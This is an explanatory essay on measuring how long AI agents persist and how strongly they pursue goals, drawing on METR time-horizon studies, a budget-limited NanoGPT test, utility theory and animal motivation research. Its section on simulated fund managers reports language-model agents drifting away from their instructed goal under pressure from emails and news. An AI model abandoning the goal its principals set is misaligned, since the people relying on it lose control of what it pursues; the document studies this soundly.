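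A time horizon doesn't show how long a model keeps trying, because it is measured in the hours a person takes to do the same task. A review on the blog emptysqua.re points out that people could fail METR's original tests by giving up, whereas models had no time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own caveat that few of the tasks punish mistakes or require efficient use of a limited resource. Models therefore lost little by trying again, and the time horizon mostly reflects their chance of success rather than what success is worth relative to the effort it takes. But it may not measure capability alone, because a model that hands in a half-finished answer has in effect given up, and METR scores this as an ordinary failure.

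The estimates are also rough. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a wide confidence interval, 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In March 2026, when the suite had about 230 tasks from about 80 families, METR (2026) examined how its choice of statistical model affected the results. One such choice, capping task length at eight hours, lowered the 50% horizon by 10–15%.

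The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

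AI models' time horizons can grow at a steady rate while the difficulty of the tasks they can do rises unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster can't work out from horizon growth alone how much a successor's chance of completing a particular task will rise.

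In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't show reliability. For an agent deciding whether to start a task, the right bar depends on how much success is worth relative to the cost of an attempt. A 10% chance is enough if success is worth ten times the cost, but the agent needs an 80% chance if success is worth only 1.25 times the cost.

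The kind of task also matters. In October 2026, when the task length on METR's chart was approaching a working week, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models (inference and serving). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of real research task an AI can complete is growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. The two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but the gap gives good reason to distrust forecasts based on METR's tasks alone. METR's update found a similar weakness in open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),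 METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### When attempts cost money

METR has also given weaker and stronger models the same task with a fixed spending limit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Six models started from a highly optimised version and could each spend up to $10,000 per run. METR compared their progress with that of human contributors, who need about $2,500 worth of work for every 1% gain in speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain.

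GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains were noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster. If GPT-5 had stopped after spending $100, it would have saved money and lost nothing, but Opus 4.8 might have missed a real improvement by stopping that early. The sensible stopping point therefore changed between model generations, even though the task and the value of a faster program stayed the same.

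The human contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A long run of failures was normal for people who eventually succeeded, so an agent that quit after its first few bad ideas might be giving up too soon. But GPT-5 couldn't tell from its failures alone whether the next idea would work or the task was too hard for it.

### Portfolio managers that change goals

An agent may also keep working on a long task but stop pursuing the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and the less capable GPT-4o mini. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. At each step, which represented three months, the agent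 read news and stock prices and could buy or sell.

In the first experiment, investors and staff sent emails criticising the fund's direction, and news stories described competitors doing better. These messages pushed the agent towards another goal, such as profit, but never directly told it to change. As with the block-stacking score, the researchers compared each model with itself. The drift score was the share of the budget the model invested in suitable stocks without pressure, minus its share under pressure, so a fall from 90% to 60% would give a score of 0.3.

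Every model drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Drift scores over 30 steps ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. In the profit version, the more capable models drifted more. Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal", and an order to ignore the other goal, greatly reduced drift in every model, and proportionally more in the more capable ones.

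In the second experiment, the agents had instructions to pursue profit until the fund grew to a set size, then switch to cutting emissions. These instructions always included the stronger wording. Sonnet did best this time, with no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, or more than 90,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

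Taken alone, the profit version of the first experiment might suggest that stronger models abandon their goals more easily, while the second experiment would suggest the opposite. In the second experiment, an agent that kept buying profitable stocks after the switch persisted too long in its temporary goal and too little in its main one.

Some of GPT-4o mini's drift in the second experiment may reflect low capability rather than less concern for emissions. The comparison run showed that a model could choose low-emission stocks, but not that it could notice when the temporary phase had ended, which required looking up the fund's size. When the researchers asked the models at the end what goal they were pursuing, GPT-4o mini usually gave one that didn't match its main goal, while Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini may have lost track of its instructions, or it may just have been describing what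 it had been doing.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the temporary phase. When they replaced it with an equally long message that repeated a single token, drift was much lower on nearly every measure, so distance from the original instructions doesn't explain most of it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that models tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as a trained rat may keep pressing a lever out of habit for food it no longer wants. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

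All four models are now old, and the test covers one pair of goals in one simulated market. Sonnet's scores in the second experiment were so close to zero that the test couldn't have detected much improvement in a successor. Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare future models.

### Do stronger models become more coherent?

An agent may stop at very different points when it repeats the same task, in which case one run is poor evidence of what even the same model will do next time. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide a way to measure this inconsistency. They split a model's error into two parts:

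error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes, such as choosing a different answer each time. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

Suppose two agents should each put 100 units of money into low-emission stocks every quarter. The older one invests 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the newer one invests 98, with a standard deviation of 4.

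| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 25 | 125 | 0.2 |
| Newer | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |

The newer agent is closer to the target and varies less, but its error-incoherence is four times as high because its bias has shrunk faster than its variance. Error-incoherence can therefore rise even when an agent pursues a goal more reliably.

The paper builds on Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 proposal that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. In an artificial test environment, Hägele and colleagues found that variance came to dominate the error as models grew. They expect such failures to resemble industrial accidents, while failures dominated by bias would look like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. But a consistent error needn't come from a wrong goal. For example,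 an agent that always misreads the same column of figures has a large bias, which correcting the misreading might fix.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) seem to suggest the opposite in *Utility Engineering*. They collected separate preferences from language models and tested whether these fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the model prefers. They report that the preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models, and conclude that value systems have already emerged in AI.

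A model with coherent preferences that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A model that answered at random would still pass this test for three-quarters of sets of three outcomes, because only two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. A convincing result therefore needs many comparisons. Larger models may also give more coherent answers because they understand the questions better or are more consistent in general, even if the outcomes matter no more to them.

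The two findings can both be true. Mazeika and colleagues studied preferences between outcomes, while Hägele and colleagues studied how much of a model's error is random variation. A successor model could have more orderly preferences and make fewer mistakes, even if a larger share of those mistakes were random. Neither finding shows how long the model would persist at a task. A model can consistently prefer a finished program to an unfinished one and still stop at the first error message, especially if the test of its preferences didn't measure how much work it would do to finish.

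### What to expect from the next generation

Persistence may be a stable trait of a model. Some evidence fits this. The models stacking blocks ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, and Arike and colleagues found patterns of drift that capability alone didn't explain. But the models' order changed between their two experiments, and a few extra sentences in the instructions greatly reduced drift. The trait would also be useful for forecasting only if it carried over to the next model. If it does, a successor from the same developer should persist about as long as its predecessor when each is given tasks equally difficult for it, after allowing for cost.

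Another possibility is that each round of training resets how persistent a model is. A developer that rewards short answers may produce a model that stops early, then make the next one more persistent by rewarding finished work. Persistence could then rise or fall between generations, and two equally capable models could differ widely. The evidence for this is indirect. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which they attribute to training that encourages those qualities. But they studied only goals given in instructions, not goals acquired in training.

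If persistence mainly follows from capability, a successor should try longer at tasks that have just come within its reach. It should change little on easy tasks, which it usually completes before its willingness to continue matters. It may stop sooner on impossible tasks, because it can recognise that they are impossible. Sonnet's success at switching goals supports this account. Claude Sonnet 5 was also more ready than a much smaller model to retry tools that failed by chance, which supports it too. However, the more capable models drifted more in the profit version, which counts against it.

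When a stronger agent gets the same long task, its greater capability probably explains much of the change in behavior, because many tasks that were nearly hopeless become feasible. Training may well explain much of the rest. It can change both the value of success and the cost of continuing, so the two explanations are compatible. A trait passed from one generation of agents to the next is the least supported of the three explanations.

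To compare these explanations, researchers would have to give the models different tasks, perhaps chosen so that each model succeeds on, say, 35% of attempts. They could then set the same payment for success and the same price per attempt for every model. They would also need to check that the models gave similar estimates of their own chances. If capability explains the differences, every model should then stop at about the same point. If persistence is an inherited trait, stopping points should be similar within a developer's line of models but differ between developers. If training sets persistence afresh in each model, stopping points could differ even between a model and its successor. To test the effect of training more directly, researchers could take two copies of one model, reward only one of them for brevity, and compare how long each persists.

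Researchers would have to measure success rates on the chosen tasks instead of estimating them from a time horizon. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, so a 12-hour task meant to give it an even chance of success could be much easier or much harder.

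## Whether goal strength is a quantity apart from utility scale and cost

Researchers can offer two language models the same payment for finishing a task and charge both the same price per attempt, but the payment may still matter more to one than to the other. Animal researchers had the same problem. Their most careful corrections, including essential value and the surface fitted to data from rats working for brain stimulation, produced a ratio of value to cost. Utility theory gives reasons to doubt that value exists as a separate number, so better experiments may not be able to isolate it.

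### A scale without a unit

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to turn preferences into numbers. Suppose a mink prefers a swim to a food pellet, and a pellet to nothing. An experimenter offers it a choice between a certain pellet and a gamble that gives it a swim with probability q and otherwise nothing. If the mink has no preference between them when q is one quarter, we can assign a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 1 to the pellet and 4 to the swim. If the mink's choices meet a few consistency conditions, it will always choose the option with the highest average utility.

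Other numbers for nothing, the pellet and the swim work just as well, such as 0, 10 and 40, or 5, 7 and 13. The theory doesn't fix the zero or the unit of utility, and the same is true of temperature scales. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50. Similarly, the utility of the swim is four times that of the pellet on the 0, 10, 40 scale but less than twice on the 5, 7, 13 scale. On both scales, however, the gain from nothing to a swim is four times the gain from nothing to a pellet. So to call a goal "twice as strong", we have to measure the gain from reaching it against another gain.

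In the model of when to stop, V is a gain in utility and c is a loss, so changing the unit of utility multiplies both by the same number and leaves the stopping point, aV/c − a − b, unchanged. With an open mind, an agent with V = 10 and c = 1 stops after eight failures, and so does one with V = 1,000 and c = 100. They also refuse the same detours and accept the same gambles. More precise measurement couldn't distinguish the two agents, because in this theory both sets of numbers describe the same preferences. Doubling V alone does change an agent's preferences, because success is then worth twenty attempts instead of ten.

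### Random errors hide the scale too

Real animals sometimes choose the worse option. A common model of noisy choice gives the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B))).

Here β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At zero the agent chooses at random, and at high values it hardly ever makes a mistake. If a mouse at a junction heads for cheese on 80% of its runs, β multiplied by the difference in utility must be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Many pairs of numbers have that product:

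| Utility gained from cheese | β | Runs towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 80% |

The first row could describe a careful mouse that mildly likes cheese, and the last a careless mouse that craves it. Watching more runs improves the estimate of the product of carefulness and liking but doesn't separate the two.

Adding a cost helps only in part. Suppose the mouse must press a lever k times to get the cheese and each press lowers its utility by c, so the exponent becomes −β(V − kc). The experimenter can find the number of presses at which the mouse chooses the cheese half the time, which is V/c. How sharply its choices change around that point gives βc. These two measurements can't determine all three unknowns (β, V and c), so the experimenter still can't find V on its own.

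The model also assumes that mistakes are random. A pheasant that pecks a clear plastic wall forty times before going round it makes the same mistake repeatedly, and anyone fitting a model of this kind to its behaviour would tend to infer a preference for pecking the wall.

### What an agent wants and how badly it plans

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what a person wants from their actions. They allow for any kind of mistake by the person. To make the inference easier, they assume the program is given the person's policy, π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. The program has to split this policy into a reward function, R, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns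 those values into actions. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and blunders. A pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward. A rat that stops after 100 presses could want food moderately and plan well, or want it intensely and plan poorly.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They start from any pair that fits, including the simplest. A short instruction to apply its planner to its reward function recovers the policy. A few more lines then turn the policy into any of these pairs:

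- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply follows the policy.
- The person wants only to do whatever the policy says, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing what the policy says, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each is at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair, so we can't confidently rule it out by preferring simpler pairs, even though under the first one nothing matters to the person.

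A similar trick reverses any goal. We can take a sensible account of a rat that works for food, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts. The two changes cancel out, and the account now describes a rat that hates food and is consistently wrong about how to avoid it. This rat behaves exactly like the first, and its program is nearly the same length.

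Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that any account people would find reasonable is more complex than the three odd ones, because it would have to specify every bias and its size. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are rational.

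### Simplicity, assumptions and varied tasks

Critics have replied that the argument would also undermine physics. Someone could "explain" everything that has ever happened with an empty universe and a law that lists every event, or with the full list as the starting point and a law that does nothing. Both explanations require little information beyond the list, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature. The critics add that a complicated account of a person's wants and biases could still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour.

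This is a good objection to the claim that reasonable accounts are more complex than the odd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. It is less effective against the reversed goal. Even if the sensible account is the shortest, the reversed account is nearly as short, and further observation can't favour either because they make identical predictions. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, because an account in which the person wants nothing and the planner just follows the policy runs about as fast as the policy itself.

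Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and how they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some beliefs that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Even the weak assumption that animals do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the food-hating rat. The same kind of judgement protects against false negatives. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean that the agent wanted to fail.

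Looking inside the agent can provide further evidence. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him. Both motives lead to the same action here, but a program for the first would judge her chances from the cards and stay in when she was likely to win, while a program for the second would judge them from Bob's confidence and stay in when she was likely to lose. Reading the program shows which motive she has only if the observer knows what its variables stand for, and that is much harder to work out in a brain.

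Another approach is to watch the agent in many environments. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2016 analysis by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, which found that this can remove every ambiguity about the agent's utility scale except its zero and unit, provided the agent always acts optimally. If the agent may be irrational, watching it in more environments isn't guaranteed to help, because it can make a different planning mistake in each one.

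An experimenter who varies the weight of a door or the length of a journey therefore has to assume that the change doesn't affect how well the animal plans. A heavier door, for example, is assumed to make the trip more tiring without making the mink worse at judging whether the swim is worth it. This assumption is often reasonable, and it lets the experimenter interpret a change in behaviour as a response to cost. But even if the assumption is right, the unit is still missing.

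### The mouse and the cheese

An observer can also avoid the problem by measuring something other than how much the goal matters. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that observers are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does.

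To calculate the score, the observer first chooses a possible goal, expressed as a utility function. The observer then imagines agents with that goal at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, each behaving as randomly as its level of success allows, and finds the one whose behaviour best predicts the real agent's. The score is how much better this prediction is than one that assumes the real agent acts completely at random.

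In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese −1. If the mouse goes the right way with probability x, the best-fitting imagined mouse does too, and the score is

x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) + ln 2.

The first two terms measure how well the imagined mouse predicts the real one, and ln 2 removes what a random guess would achieve.

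| Runs towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Doubling both utilities changes none of these scores. For the mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time, the best-fitting β halves, from about 0.69 to 0.35, and the predictions stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues designed the score to be unaffected by utility scale. If β were fixed at 1, the perfect mouse would appear more goal-directed whenever the observer wrote its utilities in larger numbers.

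The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives that the agent is pursuing the goal instead of acting at random. If a mouse goes towards the cheese in eight runs out of ten, that sequence is about seven times as likely under the best-fitting model as under random choice. If it goes towards the cheese in all ten, the sequence is 1,024 times as likely. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes towards it, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that an observer could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

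Poor ability lowers the score because it makes behaviour harder to predict from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues showed this with simulated agents that had to cross a small, windy grid to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they replaced more of the best moves with random ones, the score fell towards zero, although the goal stayed the same. In a second test, they made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four. Although the agents always followed the best policy, their scores for reaching the goal fell because more policies would now have done well.

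The observer can correct for some kinds of inability, but the correction depends on how the observer describes the task. Suppose the mouse always follows its nose and goes the wrong way on a fifth of its runs because the smell is unreliable. It scores 0.19 if the observer describes it as perceiving the position of the cheese, and 0.69 if the observer describes it as perceiving the unreliable smell. The bacterium swimming up a gradient likewise looked efficient or wasteful depending on whether its sensors counted as part of the task.

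The score also depends on whether the utility function includes costs. Suppose an agent always refuses a detour costing 12 to reach a goal worth 10. If the utility function includes the cost, the refusal is optimal and the score is 0.69. If the function counts only reaching the goal, the agent always makes the worse choice and would score −0.69 with the negative sign. The score can therefore show that quitting is sensible, but only after the observer has decided what the detour and the goal are worth to the agent.

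MacDermott and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean it is absent, because the observer may have left out the variable the agent cares about.

### Strength as an exchange rate

The mink's gambles suggest a way to define goal strength. The gain from a swim was four times the gain from a pellet on every scale, so its goal of swimming could have a strength of "four pellets". On this view, a goal is stronger the more the agent would give up of its other goals for it. This is close to what people ordinarily mean when they say that someone who turns down a promotion to stay near her parents cares more about being near them than about the promotion.

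Work and waiting can serve the same purpose as gambles. If a mink will work at most V₁/c for a swim and V₂/c for a toy, dividing one by the other removes c and leaves V₁/V₂. This is why the ratio between two flavours in Restaurant Row didn't depend on the value of the rat's time. The rationality parameter can also cancel. If a mouse chooses cheese over nothing 80% of the time and grain over nothing 94% of the time, it gains about twice as much from grain as from cheese, provided it is equally error-prone in both choices. A weak or careless animal can therefore have the same exchange rate as a strong or careful one.

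An exchange rate of this kind seems to be the best candidate for a measurable goal strength, but it depends on an assumption about effort. On average, the mink pushed up to 2 kg for the bath and 1.28 kg for the toys. If effort is proportional to weight, the bath was worth about 1.6 times as much as the toys. If effort rises with the square of the weight, the bath was worth about 2.4 times as much. The order is the same either way.

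The rate also applies only to particular amounts and circumstances. A hungry mink's first pellet may be worth much more to it than its hundredth, so the number of pellets a swim is worth changes during a meal. Some agents may refuse to trade at all, in which case there is no rate to calculate. A parent, for example, might not accept even the smallest risk to a child for any sum of money.

### When measures of one drive disagree

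This definition assumes the agent has a single strength for each goal, whatever it has to do or endure to reach it. Psychologists made a similar assumption about drives such as hunger and thirst. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the idea of drive dominated much of the thinking about reward from 1900 to the 1970s. Researchers usually thought of a drive as an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to act, and of relief from that state as the reward. If hunger were one quantity of this kind, a hungrier rat should eat more, work harder for food and put up with a worse taste.

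Neal Miller's overeating rats broke this pattern by eating more but working less. *Neuroscience*, a page on a website about Miller's work, describes another puzzle from his laboratory. Electrical stimulation of one part of the hypothalamus made rats eat at once and show all the other signs of hunger. If hunger is unpleasant, the rats should have wanted to turn the current off, but they pressed a lever to turn it on. The page uses the overeating rats to show why researchers need several kinds of measurement. In 1959 the ethologist Robert Hinde argued along related lines against what he called "unitary drives".

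Measures can disagree in people too. *Relationships between human thirst, hunger, drinking, and feeding* found that neither people's ratings of hunger and thirst nor changes in those ratings strongly predicted their energy intake. This is weaker evidence against a single drive, since people also eat out of habit or because food is available, and a single drive could affect both ratings and intake even if each is a noisy measure. But when one measure rises and the other falls, as in the overeating rats, something besides that drive must have changed.

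Inventing a drive for each behaviour doesn't help explain it. Schultheiss and Wirth (2018) give the example of an aggression drive whose only evidence is the aggressive behaviour it is meant to explain. They see an advantage in biological methods, which can provide evidence other than the behaviour itself. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* revives parts of the old theory by linking reward to the body's needs. Its model can explain why animals respond before they have any physical deficit and why a light that predicts food becomes valuable. A model like this still needs another exchange rate to compare different needs, such as a drop in temperature with a loss of water.

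Experimenters could test whether an animal values two things in a fixed ratio by making it do different things to get them, such as pressing a lever or waiting. Suppose a rat will press a lever up to 60 times for food and 20 times for shelter. If every press is equally tiring, the rat values food three times as much as shelter. If it will also wait up to 30 seconds for food and 10 for shelter, the two ratios agree. If it will wait only 10 seconds for either, the ratio is three for pressing and one for waiting, so there is no single answer to how much more the rat values food than shelter.

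Each way of imposing a cost should change only the cost. A bitter taste would be a poor choice for this comparison because it makes the food itself worse without affecting the shelter.

### Comparing one agent with another

Even if each animal passes that test, "this mink cares twice as much about swimming as that one" may still have no definite meaning. Suppose two mink gain the following from each good, compared with having nothing:

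| | Pellet | Swim | Hour of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mink C | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Mink D | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Swimming matters twice as much to C as to D when measured in pellets, but four times as much to D when measured in hours of warmth, since a swim is worth half an hour of warmth to C and two hours to D. If the swim itself is the unit, it matters equally to both. The animals' choices don't determine which unit is right. Someone could set each animal's best possible outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, but that would just assume that the full range of outcomes matters equally to both.

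Comparisons of goal strength still hold if they name the unit. C would give up more pellets for a swim than D would, and D would give up more warmth. C also prefers warmth to swimming, while D prefers swimming to warmth. A company choosing between two AI agents may need to know only that one will spend up to $500 of its budget to finish a job and the other up to $100. The company can use these limits to predict its bill, though the second agent may value finishing just as much and be more reluctant to spend money.

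Comparisons over time work the same way. If a mink pushes harder for the bath than it did last month but no harder for food, swimming has probably become more important to it relative to food, unless it was already pushing as hard as it could for food. If it pushes harder for everything, it may just have become stronger.

One animal may feel the lack of a swim more intensely than another, but the evidence for this has to come from something other than their choices, such as stress hormones. Researchers who compare hormone levels must then assume that the same rise in cortisol means the same distress in both animals.

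Showing that an agent has a goal at all requires less than any of these. If success is better for the agent than failure, V is positive, and changing the unit can't make it zero or negative. An observer who assumes that the agent does better than chance at getting what it wants can test whether V is positive by making the detour take almost no effort and showing the agent how to take it. If the agent then goes round the obstacle, it had a reason to reach the other side, even if it had refused every harder route.
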